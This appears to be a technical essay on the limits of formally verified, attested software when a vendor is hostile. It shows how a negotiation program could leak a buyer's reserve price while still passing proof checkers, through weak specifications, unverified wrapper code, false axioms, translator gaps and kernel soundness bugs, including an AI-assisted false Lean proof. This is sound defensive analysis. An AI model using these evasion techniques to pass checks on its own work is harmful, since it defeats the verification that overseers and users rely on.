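Vacuity checking comes from model checking, a technique in which a tool explores every state that a model of a system can reach. Kupferman and Vardi observe in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* that most such tools produce a counterexample when a property fails but offer no comparable evidence when it holds. Purandare and Somenzi (2002), in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, describe vacuity detection as a search for properties that hold and would still hold if strengthened. They credit Beer and colleagues with an efficient algorithm for a restricted class of properties, which Kupferman and Vardi extended to more expressive properties.

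In a simple version, the tool takes a property $\varphi$ that holds in a model $M$, replaces some part $\psi$ with "false" so that the property becomes stronger, and checks it again. The property is vacuous if both versions hold:

$$M \models \varphi \quad\text{and}\quad M \models \varphi[\psi \leftarrow \text{false}].$$

In the `verified` example, $\psi$ is "the reply does not reveal reserve". The stronger property is then "if the seller is verified, then false", which can hold only if no seller is ever verified. It does hold, so the tool detects the trick.

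The buyer can't run this check because they can't see the program, but an auditor running inside a TEE could run it and include the result in its verdict. A vendor who expects this can make `verified` return true for only one seller, which the vendor never expects the program to encounter. The program then passes the check because the condition can be met, but it still doesn't satisfy the stronger property.

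Silva and colleagues use a simpler test for contradictory preconditions. They add the claim "false" at the end of the code Dafny verifies. If Dafny can prove it, the assumptions contradict each other, but they may still do so if it can't, because Dafny doesn't find every proof.

#### Changing the program or the specification

Another approach is to deliberately introduce faults into the program and check whether the verifier rejects it. *MutDafny* (2025) presents a tool that makes small changes to a Dafny program and verifies each altered version against the original specification. If an altered program passes, the specification may be too weak to exclude the fault.

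An altered program can also still meet the specification because the change doesn't affect what the program does. Silva and colleagues therefore run the original and altered programs on up to 200 sampled inputs and look for different outputs. An input that produces different outputs, together with the proofs that both programs meet the specification, shows that the specification is weak, and anyone can recheck this evidence. The crudest change, replacing the whole program with one that returns default values such as zero or an empty list, exposed the most weak specifications, 69% of those in a sample of 431.

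The fact that an altered program passes a specification is, alone, a poor guide to whether the specification is weak. Among the specifications for which the tool found no certificate and relied on a score, 72 were strong, and 61 of those passed at least one altered program that behaved exactly like the original.

Goldweber and colleagues change the specification rather than the program. They generate slightly stronger versions of it and rerun the proof. If a stronger version still holds, the program does more than the original specification requires, and someone has to decide whether the specification should have required that extra behaviour. Of the 61 stronger versions that held in their tests, they judged 13 to be false alarms.

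These methods treat the program as a guide to what its author intended, which is sensible when the author is honest. But Goldweber and colleagues acknowledge that changing the specification may reveal nothing if the program and the specification are wrong in the same way. A dishonest vendor should be expected to supply a program and specification that match in this way.

The scoring method in *SpecRL* has the same limitation. It takes the program's outputs as correct, alters them, and scores a specification by the share of altered outputs it rejects. In one example, the program should return the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. A specification that only requires the result to be at least as large as every element accepts 100 as the maximum of 3, 1, 4, 1, 5. This specification rejects one of four wrong outputs, while a specification that also requires the result to be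 in the list rejects three. The method would give a high score to a specification for the vendor's negotiator that made the 80% rule compulsory.

#### Comparing with a stronger reference

A relying party can avoid depending on the vendor's program if someone it trusts has written a better specification for the same task. Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, make the comparison with two logical checks. Write $P$ and $Q$ for the precondition and postcondition under examination, and $P^*$ and $Q^*$ for those of the reference. The candidate is at least as strong as the reference if

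$$P^* \Rightarrow P \quad\text{and}\quad P^* \Rightarrow (Q \Rightarrow Q^*).$$

The first part shows that the candidate's guarantee covers every input the reference covers, which catches a precondition that is never true. The second shows that any output the candidate permits for those inputs is also acceptable under the reference. The faulty sorting specification fails the second part, since a list can be in order without containing the right numbers. Yan and colleagues needed such a check because models they rewarded only for passing the verifier drifted towards trivial specifications.

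An industry body could write a reference specification for a common purpose, and buyers could reuse it to check vendors' specifications. This would reveal any vendor who offered less than the reference requires, but not a requirement missing from the reference itself. If the reference also forbids only messages equal to the reserve price, the program that sends that price minus one still passes.

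### Repair, and why the search never ends

A witness is useful because it shows what the specification leaves out. Agrawal gave a model each witness, along with a test input, the expected output and the witness's output, and had it strengthen the specification just enough to exclude that kind of error. He then had a model write programs for 16 tasks, with three attempts at each.

| Specification the model worked from | Successful programs out of 48 |
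|---|---|
| Weakened | 14 |
| Repaired, using witnesses found with corrective feedback | 30 |
| Repaired, using witnesses found and saved without feedback | 39 |
| Full | 44 |

The best repairs recovered 25 of the 30 successes that separate the weakened specifications from the full ones.

The figure of 14, out of 42 programs that had passed the weakened specifications, needs careful interpretation. The prompts included the specification, the task in plain language and some test cases, so not knowing the purpose can't fully explain why so many programs failed. The count also depends on the verifier, so some of the failed programs may have behaved correctly in a form that Verus couldn't prove.

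Agrawal could certify witnesses because he knew which requirement he had removed. In practice, a buyer doesn't know which requirement her property leaves out, or she would add it. She can still search for a program that satisfies the property, run it, and decide whether she objects to the result.

If she finds no witness, that is only weak evidence that the specification has no gap. Every specification in Agrawal's experiment had a gap, yet 59 of the 144 attempts without feedback failed to produce a witness. On one task, the specification required nothing of the output, and only 2 of 12 attempts succeeded. If attempts are independent and succeed at that rate, three attempts will all fail 58% of the time. More attempts improve the odds, but a search can't try every program that could satisfy a property, because there is no limit to how many there are.

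A proof can cover every program at once if the property to be proved is stated formally. Silva and colleagues show that a specification is strong by using Dafny to prove that two calls to the same method on the same input must return equal results. Dafny checks each call using only the method's specification, not its code, so a successful proof means that any two programs meeting the specification would return the same results, though those results could be wrong. In one exercise, the specification permitted exactly one behaviour, but manual inspection showed that it wasn't the behaviour the task described.

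To prove a specification complete with respect to the purpose, the buyer would have to show that every program in $L$ is also in $G$, which requires a formal definition of $G$. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, explains that no algorithm can ensure that a specification matches the user's intent, because the intent exists only informally. If the buyer could write $G$ as a formula, she could require the vendor to attest to that formula directly, but she would still have to decide whether it captured everything she wanted.

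## Unverified code around a verified core

Even a specification that captured everything the buyer wanted would protect her only in the code that the proof covers, and proofs rarely cover a whole program. Developers usually prove the difficult part, such as an encryption algorithm, and write the rest without proofs, including the code that reads messages from the network, saves files and reports errors. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, uses the term "verification boundary" for the line between code with machine-checked proofs and code that people trust without them. The trusted code outside this boundary belongs to the trusted computing base, along with the compiler, the operating system and the proof checker.

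A proof about a component $C$ also assumes something about its surroundings, for instance that every network message arrives complete and only once. Write $A$ for these assumptions, $\varphi$ for the property, and $W[C]$ for the whole program, in which other code $W$ surrounds the component. The proof establishes

$$A \Rightarrow \varphi(C),$$

but the buyer needs $\varphi(W[C])$. To get from one to the other, she has to know that $A$ really holds and that $W$ does no harm of its own. The proof covers neither.

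### Where the vendor can put the leak

Suppose the buyer's specification now requires the opening offer to depend only on an estimate of the van's market value. This rules out a function that opens at 80% of her reserve price. The vendor writes one that opens at 80% of the estimate, and proves that it meets the requirement:

```
opening_offer(estimate, reserve)          (proved)
    ensures: the result depends only on estimate
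    return 0.8 * estimate

main(seller, reserve)                     (not proved)
    estimate = reserve
    send(seller, opening_offer(estimate, reserve))
```

The seller again receives £8,000 and can work out the buyer's limit. The proof is valid because the result of `opening_offer` depends only on the estimate, but the line that sets the estimate causes the harm.

The vendor could also put the leak after the verified function, by attaching the reference number 10000 to an honest offer. Or it could put the leak in the library code that runs the program. If that code answers every malformed message with an error report that includes part of the program's memory, the vendor's friend can send a malformed message and read the reserve price in the reply.

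Hardware attestation doesn't expose the leak, since the vendor supplies the reference value for a binary that already contains it. The certificate is true if it states only that the function `opening_offer` meets its specification. A certificate stating that the program never reveals the reserve price would be false, and a sound checker would not accept a proof of it. In Imamura's design, the source digest covers all the code, but the verdict covers only the goals listed in the audit configuration. The buyer can read those goals, but a function's name means little to her if she can't see what calls it.

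This route is also easier for the vendor than exploiting a gap in the specification, where the harmful program has to fit the gap and still pass the checker. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar point about accidental bugs. One mistake is enough to cause a bug in unverified code, but a verified component can violate its verified property only if the developers make two matching mistakes, one in the code and one in the specification or the verifier.

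### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca and colleagues studied IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data on several servers and coordinate them when machines or networks fail. Each had machine-checked proofs and between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code. The researchers spent more than eight months reading the code and testing it with a tool that duplicated network packets, interrupted disk writes and made system calls fail. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two, and they found 16 bugs in all.

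| Location | Bugs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Interface layer | 11 | Nine crashed or hung servers; others lost data or returned wrong results |
| Verification tools | 3 | Two let incorrect programs pass; one stopped the prover from running |
| Specifications | 2 | Incorrect programs could pass |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The interface layer, which the researchers call the shim layer, connects the verified code to the network, the disk and the clients. It typically has only a few hundred lines of code. Of the 11 bugs found in this layer, eight were in Verdi and three were in Chapar. IronFleet, which has the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in this layer.

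The zero in the last row is meaningful because Fonseca and colleagues were looking specifically for errors in the protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right. They also reviewed a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs. Of the 555 reports, 12 concerned protocols, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are larger, do more and have far more users to find their bugs.

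All 16 bugs were accidents in prototypes. They show where honest developers left mistakes that the proofs could not catch, but not how often a dishonest supplier would exploit the same places. Three systems are also too few to give a reliable rate for such mistakes. However, the 11 bugs in the interface layer are enough to establish that bad code there leaves the proof intact, which is all a supplier needs to know to exploit that layer.

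The mistakes in the other two groups were less visible because none of them made a server misbehave. IronFleet's build tool stopped reading the verifier's output once it reached a line reporting no errors, so it missed a later line reporting that the prover had crashed. It would then approve and build any program, even one that asserted something false. In Chapar, a check on a client program repeated the condition that led to it, so it could never fail. The remaining specification bug is IronFleet's missing exactly-once requirement, which Goldweber and colleagues later included in their own count. Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated it by changing seven lines so that the server no longer filtered out repeated requests, and the altered server still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not consider it an error, because their definition of correct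 behaviour didn't include exactly-once execution, and they added a comment to the code to make this clear.

#### From a key name to a wrong answer

The command injection bug in Verdi shows how a theorem can stay true while users get wrong results. Verdi's verified core makes a group of servers behave like a single server that executes one sequence of commands. Clients send commands as text, and the interface layer used spaces and line breaks to separate commands and arguments. It did not distinguish these separators from spaces and line breaks inside an argument.

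Fonseca and colleagues stored three values under three keys, then asked for the value of the first key. The key name they supplied also contained a line break and the text of a second request. The interface layer treated this as two commands and passed both to the core. The core copied both to the other servers, executed them correctly and in the same order on every server, and produced two answers.

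The client had made one request, so it read one answer and left the other unread. When it next asked for the first key, it got the leftover answer, which was the value of the second key. When it then asked for the second key, it got the value of the first. Every answer now arrived one request late, and the protocol between client and server had no way to match answers to requests again. The theorem still held, because it covers what the servers do with the commands they receive, not whether a client meant to send them.

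A vendor could build the same weakness into the negotiator on purpose. The seller's messages would contain prices, and the program would treat a price followed by a line break and a few more words as an instruction. If the buyer ever found the flaw, she could not easily prove bad faith, because the flaw would look just like the one Verdi's developers made by accident.

#### Assumptions about packets and memory

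Several of the other bugs came from assumptions that the environment didn't satisfy. Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but the interface layer used a protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicated packet made a server apply an old update again and overwrite a newer one. In another case, a message too large for a packet left its first part in a library's buffer, where it could combine with the next message to form a valid-looking update that no client had sent. Chapar's developers correctly answered that the guarantee holds whenever the communication properties in their model hold, which is again the statement $A \Rightarrow \varphi(C)$.

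One crash in Verdi happened in code generated from the verified source. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a recursive function that listed the missing entries ran out of stack memory. The proof did not model memory use. A recovering server could crash the others one after another by repeating its request, so the whole system could stop answering without violating the guarantee that its answers would be correct.

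### Faults in the code that runs the program

A more recent test shows the same division on a larger scale. In April 2026, Gopinathan, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, examined lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. One of the main theorems concerns any data $x$ smaller than a gigabyte and any compression level $\ell$:

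$$\mathrm{decompress}(\mathrm{compress}(x,\ell)) = x.$$

The theorem is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. It covers only files that the library's own compressor made, but an attacker would supply files made some other way.

Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation so that an AI agent attacking the code would not learn that it was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, a total of 105,823,818 executions, and found no case where the verified code read or wrote outside the memory assigned to it. Compression libraries written in C have had such memory faults for decades.

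It did find one in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on while it runs. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserves $24 + n$, and it keeps the total in a 64-bit number. If $n$ is the largest such number, the total wraps around:

$$24 + (2^{64}-1) \equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}}.$$

The runtime therefore reserved about 23 bytes and then tried to read an enormous amount of data into them. A 156-byte archive with a false size in its header triggered the fault. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026) records the fix on 14 April, after which the program reports that it is out of memory instead.

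The second fault, which began with the same unchecked size as the first, was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads those headers. The developers had proved no theorems about the parser. It accepted the stated size without comparing it with the actual size of the file, so an archive that claimed to hold several exabytes made the program request more memory than the machine had and crash.

It is impressive that fuzzing found no faults in the verified code, but fuzzers mostly detect crashes and misuse of memory. A decompressor that secretly sent its author a copy of each file would probably have passed all 106 million runs.

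Gopinathan compares the outcome with earlier work on CompCert, a C compiler whose developers proved that the machine code it produces behaves like the source program. In 2011, Yang and colleagues tested 11 compilers with randomly generated programs and found more than 325 bugs. According to Fonseca and colleagues, 11 of these were in CompCert. Gopinathan notes that none were in its verified optimisation stages, but that its unverified front end, which reads the source code, did have bugs.

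Attestation has its own trusted computing base. A chip's root of trust checks and measures the software the chip starts, so every later report depends on it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a flaw that an AI model found while reviewing the code of Caliptra, one such root of trust. The flaw was in the firmware update process and could have let Caliptra run firmware it had not verified. A counterpart who controlled a machine with such a flaw might be able to undermine the evidence, but one who writes the unverified part of the program does not need to tamper with it.

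### The dispute over libcrux

Lean-zip's author knew which parts of the library had proofs. A relying party usually has to learn this from the supplier, and a dispute over the cryptographic library libcrux shows how hard that can be even when all the source code is public. The company Cryspen developed libcrux and the related library hpke-rs. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi, who works at the firm Symbolic Software, reports 13 vulnerabilities in the two libraries that formal verification had not caught. He places nine in unverified code and four in the specifications and proofs. (Cryspen moved its cryptographic engineering to a spin-off in June 2026, as Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026) explains, and later versions of Kobeissi's posts call the developers CE Labs.)

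#### Nine faults outside the proofs

One of the nine concerned the order in which computers store the bytes of a number, and it caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. In another, according to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026), the verified decryption function correctly returned an error when it received a forged or damaged message. The unverified wrapper around it stopped the whole process on any error, so a single bad message could crash the program. The file already contained a line that would have handled the error properly, but a developer had commented it out.

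Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) describes a fault in how libcrux checked digital signatures under the ML-DSA standard. A signature contains a list of numbers, and the verifier must reject it if any number has an absolute value of at least $\gamma_1 - \beta$. In the smallest version of the scheme, $\gamma_1 = 131{,}072$ and $\beta = 78$, so the limit is 130,994. The code instead used $2\gamma_1 - \beta$, or 262,066. Since the signature format can't represent a number above 131,072, the check could never reject anything. A malicious signer could therefore produce signatures that libcrux accepted and other implementations rejected.

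The developers' build file listed 27 ML-DSA modules for verification, mainly arithmetic and encoding. It put the top-level code for signing and checking signatures in a second group, whose proof obligations the tool accepts without checking. The proofs were therefore meant to cover the calculations but not the decision whether a signature is valid, which is what someone relying on a signature cares about.

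#### Four claimed inside

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* sets out three of the four remaining errors, all in the material for ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on encryption keys:

- To round a division by $2^d$, one first adds half the divisor, $2^{d-1}$. The specification added 1,664, the right number for a different division a few lines earlier. With $d = 1$, it turned 0 into 832.
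- The specification of encryption left out a mathematical transformation that the standard requires.
- A lemma (a supporting theorem) claimed that certain 12-bit numbers always fit into a single bit.

The fourth error was in the specification of multiplication for ML-DSA, which computed $x \cdot x$ where it should have computed $x \cdot y$.

Kobeissi did not show that the running code gave a wrong result in any of these cases. He says that the code was right and the specification wrong in the first two, and that deployed software is unaffected in the fourth. The errors undermine the proofs as evidence. A correct proof that the code met a specification that turns 0 into 832 would have established that the code was wrong, so the code's correctness can't have come from such a proof.

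The three ML-KEM errors survived because the build did not run the relevant checks. According to Kobeissi, it never checked the proofs that should have linked the code to the two faulty specifications, but accepted them anyway. It also skipped the proofs in "slow" modules, including the one with the false lemma, unless someone changed a setting, which no automated test did. The developers' status table still marked that module as fully verified, although a comment at the top of the file gave a weaker status. The library's description, reproduced on Rust Digger's *libcrux-ml-kem* (2024), also listed serialization, which that module handles, as formally verified. Running every proof would not have exposed the ML-DSA error, because the specification stated its facts about multiplication as axioms, which the prover accepts without proof.

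#### The developers' reply

Cryspen answered the first findings on 12 February 2026, before Kobeissi published the four errors inside the proofs. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) agrees that verified software can have bugs and that users must review and test the unverified parts. He describes ten years of recurring errors in wrappers, interface code and platform-specific code, while large verified components stayed free of them. His best evidence is HACL\*, an earlier library that Firefox and Linux use. It has 135,000 lines generated from verified source and 1,800 lines of supporting C code. In nine years, its developers corrected a specification twice, and users more commonly found bugs in the 1,800 lines.

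Bhargavan also pointed out that libcrux is a pre-release library, that its repositories document which modules and properties have proofs, and that anyone relying on the proofs must trust the compiler, the prover and hax, the tool that translates the Rust code for the prover. Kobeissi's *Verification Facade* (2026) examines further gaps of this kind. Bhargavan acknowledged two recent bugs, both in unverified code, and said he had introduced one of them. He wrote that no bugs had yet appeared in the verified code and invited people to look for some. Cryspen also began rewriting its documentation to describe the guarantees more precisely.

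Kobeissi objects that the reply left out four of the first six vulnerabilities on his list, including the two he considers most dangerous, both in hpke-rs. He also says that the developers blocked his firm's account, closed its proposed fixes and later merged the same fixes under another name. The developers did give some credit publicly. Their advisory of 12 February, reproduced in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-21481* (2026), names him as the first to report one of the faults, and Symbolic Software notes that the two ML-DSA fixes in March credited their discoverer. Published severity scores also differ, with Positive Technologies listing the February fixes at 0.0 and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-76234*, a later record of the same group of faults, giving 8.7 out of 10.

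Part of the disagreement is about what "verified code" means. If it means code whose proofs a checker has accepted, the three ML-KEM errors don't refute Bhargavan's statement, since by Kobeissi's account the checker never examined the relevant proofs. If it means code that the developers presented as verified, the false lemma does refute it. A logician would naturally use the first meaning, but customers could rely only on what the developers presented as verified. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library. The main differences were in how its developers documented the scope, ran the proofs automatically and told users what was covered.

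With an attested audit, the buyer could at least learn whether the auditor ran the proofs. The audit configuration is public, so she could see any setting that skips the slow modules. She should require the auditor to check every proof and to list everything it accepted without one. Libcrux's honest developers left such exceptions in files that anyone could inspect. A vendor with private source code could put the decision to reveal her price in a skipped module, and she would not learn of it from a verdict that reported only "no errors".

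### A secure handshake and a reused key

The verified core can also be a protocol, with the unverified code in the devices that use it. When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network protected by WPA2, the two sides exchange four messages to agree on a fresh key. Researchers had proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms the identity of both sides. In 2017, Vanhoef and Piessens published KRACK, an attack in which a nearby attacker causes the third message to arrive again. Many devices then reinstalled the same key and reset the counter that they combined with it to encrypt each packet. As a result, they encrypted new packets with key and counter values they had already used, which let the attacker recover some of the contents.

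The attacker never learned the key, so the proved properties still held. The proof did not model when a device installs the key or what happens to the counter. Manufacturers fixed the problem by preventing devices from installing the key a second time.

Hpke-rs had a similar weakness that required no attacker. It numbered encrypted messages with a 32-bit counter, which runs out after about 4.3 billion messages. The code compared the counter with a limit, but the limit was far larger than the counter could hold. According to Symbolic Software, the counter in the released version would silently return to zero and start reusing values.

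### Moving the boundary outwards

The obvious response is to prove more of the program, which AI has made much easier. RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* ("Hidden errors in software") reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, produced proofs for 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries, totaling about 180 million lines. The proofs are about the compiled machine code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct.

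*Pre-QED* (2026) describes OSS-Verify, a verification method that derives each specification from a fuzz harness, a small program that testers write to feed inputs to a library. The proof shows that for every input below 64 megabytes, the program finishes normally, with no memory faults or failed assertions. It covers only the calls that the harness makes, so another program that calls the same library in a different order gets no guarantee. The property also places no limit on the output beyond what the assertions require, so a negotiator that sends the seller the reserve price and then exits normally could satisfy it.

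Verifying the trusted hardware leaves a different part uncovered. *Cerisier* (2026) notes that much of the work on TEEs proves things about the hardware or its firmware without showing that applications use it correctly. Even those proofs can have flaws: Bognar and colleagues found several errors in the verification of VRASED, an attestation system. *Cerisier* offers a logic for proving results about attested programs and their clients while arbitrary hostile code runs on the same machine. In the notation above, the aim is a guarantee of the form

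$$\forall W:\; \varphi(W[C]),$$

which holds whatever the surrounding code does. The buyer would no longer need to trust the vendor's wrapper. But no such proof is possible for the negotiator as the vendor wrote it, because `main` receives the reserve price before the verified function does. She would have to send the price encrypted to a component that the rest of the program can't read, and that component would have to obtain its own estimate of the van's value.

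## False proofs accepted by the checker

If the vendor can't find a harmful program that has the required property, it can look for one that lacks the property but passes the check anyway. The proof checker and the tools that prepare a program for it are all software, and a bug in any of them can lead to a genuine certificate for a false statement.

### From source code to verdict

A proof checker doesn't examine the running program. A translator first turns the source code into a model $M$, which describes the program in the language of logic. The developer supplies a proof that $M$ has the property $\varphi$, given some assumptions $A$. The core of the checker, called the kernel, then tests each step of the proof against fixed rules of inference. Meanwhile, a compiler turns the same source into the binary $B$ that will deal with the buyer. She wants to know that $B$ has the property, and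 to get there from the verdict she needs every link in this chain:

$$\text{the kernel accepts} \;\Rightarrow\; A \vdash \varphi(M) \;\Rightarrow\; \varphi(M) \;\Rightarrow\; \varphi(B).$$

The symbol $\vdash$ means that $\varphi(M)$ follows from $A$ by the rules.

| Link | What it depends on | What a hostile author can try |
|---|---|---|
| From acceptance to a valid proof | The kernel has no errors and nothing tampers with it | A proof that triggers an error, or code that interferes with the checker |
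| From a valid proof to a true statement about the model | The assumptions are true | A false assumption |
| From the model to the binary | Both behave alike | A language feature that the translator and the compiler treat differently |

### Five demonstrations against hax

Kobeissi's *Verification Facade*, from April 2026, is about the last two links. It examines hax, the tool that libcrux's developers use to translate Rust into F\*, a language with a built-in prover. Hax puts a program through 35 stages, each of which removes some feature of Rust, and nobody has proved that the stages preserve the program's meaning. Kobeissi sorts the gaps he found into three classes: hax translates some constructs wrongly, declares some operations without describing what they do, and lets developers insert unproved facts.

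Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* uses five small cryptographic programs as demonstrations. Each program had to be valid Rust, pass through hax without errors or warnings, differ from its model in a way that damages security, and pass ordinary functional tests.

#### A loop about which nothing follows

One program signs messages under ML-DSA, the signature standard whose size check libcrux implemented incorrectly. The program adds a random mask to a value derived from the secret key and publishes the sum only if it is small enough. Otherwise it draws a new mask and tries again. If it published every sum, an attacker could recover the key from about 1,000 signatures.

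To accept a loop, F\* requires a measure: a natural number $f(s)$, computed from the program's state $s$, that falls on every pass. Since such a number can't fall for ever, the loop must end. If the developer supplies no measure, hax fills in the constant 0, and the requirement becomes

$$f(s') < f(s), \quad\text{that is,}\quad 0 < 0.$$

No loop body can satisfy this, so F\* can't use the body to prove anything about the result. The translated loop also has the invariant "true", a condition every state meets. F\* therefore can't prove that the published sum is small enough, which the loop is there to ensure.

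A hostile developer could reverse the test, so that the program publishes the first sum that is too large and leaks the key. The translation would have the same structure as before. Kobeissi acknowledges that functional tests would catch this version, because a correct verifier would reject some of its signatures.

#### An assumption from which everything follows

Another program prepares a secret key for Ed25519, an older signature scheme. It should clear the top bit of a 256-bit number but sets it instead. The next line, an instruction to assume that the bit is clear, does nothing in the compiled Rust program but becomes an axiom in F\*.

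Let $P$ be the statement that the top bit is set. The prover now has both $P$ and $\neg P$, and any statement $Q$ follows from that pair. From $P$ it follows that "$P$ or $Q$" is true, and $\neg P$ then rules out $P$, leaving $Q$. The developer can therefore "prove" any property of the rest of the function. The vendor could do the same in the negotiator:

```
opening_offer(estimate, reserve)
    ensures: the result depends only on estimate
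    assume: 0 = 1
    return 0.8 * reserve
```

The program opens at £8,000 and the checker accepts it.

Kobeissi suggests that hax should test whether each assumption contradicts the facts already available to the prover. This test would catch `0 = 1`, but it would miss a false assumption that contradicts nothing else, such as the assumption that the vendor's pricing service never receives the reserve price. The buyer would have to judge each assumption on the auditor's list herself.

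Kobeissi also writes that only a test of the prepared number itself would reveal the Ed25519 fault. That seems too strong, because standard Ed25519 test data include the public key for each secret key, and this fault changes the public key.

#### What passed and what didn't

The other three programs concern arithmetic and sampling in ML-KEM and the cipher ChaCha20. In Rust's debug mode, a sum too large for its type stops the program, and hax models this behaviour. In release mode, which developers normally use for finished software, the sum wraps around, so 250 + 10 in an eight-bit number gives 4. The proof for the ML-KEM arithmetic therefore shows that the program gives the right answer or stops. The shipped version can also give a wrong answer if its caller passes a number outside the permitted range. Imamura's design gives the auditor and the builder the same compiler settings, but that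 doesn't help if the translator ignores them.

ChaCha20 rotates groups of bits by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places. Hax's library declares rotation without defining it, so a version that rotated by 15, 11, 7 and 6 would also verify. Kobeissi's program uses the right numbers, and he classes this gap as a limit on what the proof covers. The sampling program must return only numbers below 3,329. It has the same zero measure as the signing loop, and hax translates its early exit from the loop into an operation with no definition.

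In F\*'s full verification mode, the Ed25519, ChaCha20 and arithmetic programs passed. The signing and sampling programs failed, which Symbolic Software attributes to a limitation in how F\*'s solver handles nested recursive definitions, not to the planted faults. Those two are weaker examples, since a buyer who insisted on full verification would have seen them fail. They still matter because projects that use hax tend to put modules with such loops on the list that F\* accepts without checking.

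Kobeissi concedes that hax verifies a useful class of code: loops with fixed bounds, arithmetic with explicit limits, and array operations at known positions. For such code, it generates real proof obligations about overflow. It also treats postconditions as claims to prove, and he confirmed by experiment that F\* rejects a function that violates its postcondition. He told the developers about the zero measure before publishing, and says the fix takes one line.

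He planted all these faults himself, so they show what a hostile author could do with hax but aren't evidence of faults in libcrux. In his February reply, Bhargavan had already listed hax among the tools that users must trust. In *hax*, Bhargavan, Buyse and colleagues describe a tool that can pass programs to several provers. Having several provers helps if one has a fault, but an error in the stages before the provers would reach all of them.

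### When the compiled program differs from its definition

Lean doesn't need a translator like hax, because developers write the program and its proof in the same language, but the compiled code can still differ from the definition that the proofs use. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes an example that the security firm found with GPT-5.6. Under Lean's logical definition, requesting one byte of text at an extremely high position returned an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole text.

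Lean's native evaluation option lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code. Trail of Bits used this option to prove that a piece of text was not empty, then used the logical definition to prove that the same text was empty, and derived Fermat's Last Theorem from the contradiction. The trick was visible in Lean's list of the axioms behind the theorem, because native evaluation adds an axiom for each result it supplies.

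But a vendor could have exploited the same mismatch without native evaluation. It could have proved from the logical definition that the message to the seller is empty, then compiled a program that sends the whole text, including the reserve price. The list of axioms would have looked normal because the proof about the logical definition would have been valid. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory fault behind the mismatch about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining difference within five days.

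Similar faults affect zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about private data without revealing the data. The tools turn a program into a set of equations, and the prover supplies hidden values, called a witness, that should satisfy them. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested four such toolchains by injecting false witnesses. It reports 13 bugs, seven of which could let a false claim pass. Six of the seven were found because a toolchain accepted a false witness, which tests with honest inputs would never have supplied.

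### The Collatz "disproof"

*The Equational Theories Project* (2025) distinguishes a proof that assumes something false from one that exploits a soundness bug, a fault that makes the kernel certify a false statement even when the proof assumes nothing false. Listing the axioms a proof uses reveals a false assumption but not a soundness bug.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and according to *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026), the list of axioms was empty. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan, who had found the memory fault in Lean's runtime in April, reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", from which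 any statement follows.

Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explained the fault in a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. For certain definitions of new data types, the kernel builds an auxiliary type. It dropped any arguments that the auxiliary type didn't use and never checked them. An ill-formed argument among them could make the kernel accept a false proof. Lean's front end does check these arguments, so a proof's author had to bypass the front end with a metaprogram (code that runs while Lean processes a proof).

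The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did check the arguments that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated fault. When a proof extracted a field from a record, nanoda didn't confirm that the record was of the right type. Kumar's proof extracted a field from a record of the wrong type inside an argument that Lean's kernel skipped.

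A week before Gopinathan's report, Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda fault and Bailey's checker had received a fix. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the kernel fix, suggested that models had become strong enough to find such bugs. It is unclear whether the model knew of the nanoda fault or found it independently.

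### Code that runs during the check

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest authors, who may make mistakes, from malicious ones, who exploit bugs or mislead the user. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. For such proofs, it recommends comparator, a tool that builds the proof in a sandbox, exports it in a plain format and checks it outside the sandbox.

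Hanson (2026) built an earlier false proof, described in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, by using a metaprogram to place a malformed number in memory. The kernel's fast arithmetic gave contradictory answers about the number's size, which allowed a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Two tools, lean4checker and SafeVerify, accepted the proof. Comparator didn't, because it exported the number as text and read it back as an ordinary number. In the same discussion, the Lean developer Henrik Böving described everyday Lean as a fast path that assumes a well-meaning user.

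Imamura's auditor has the hardware sign its verdict. If the vendor's metaprogram took control of the auditor, it might obtain a signature for any verdict the vendor chose. The auditor should therefore run the vendor's code in a sandbox that can't request signatures.

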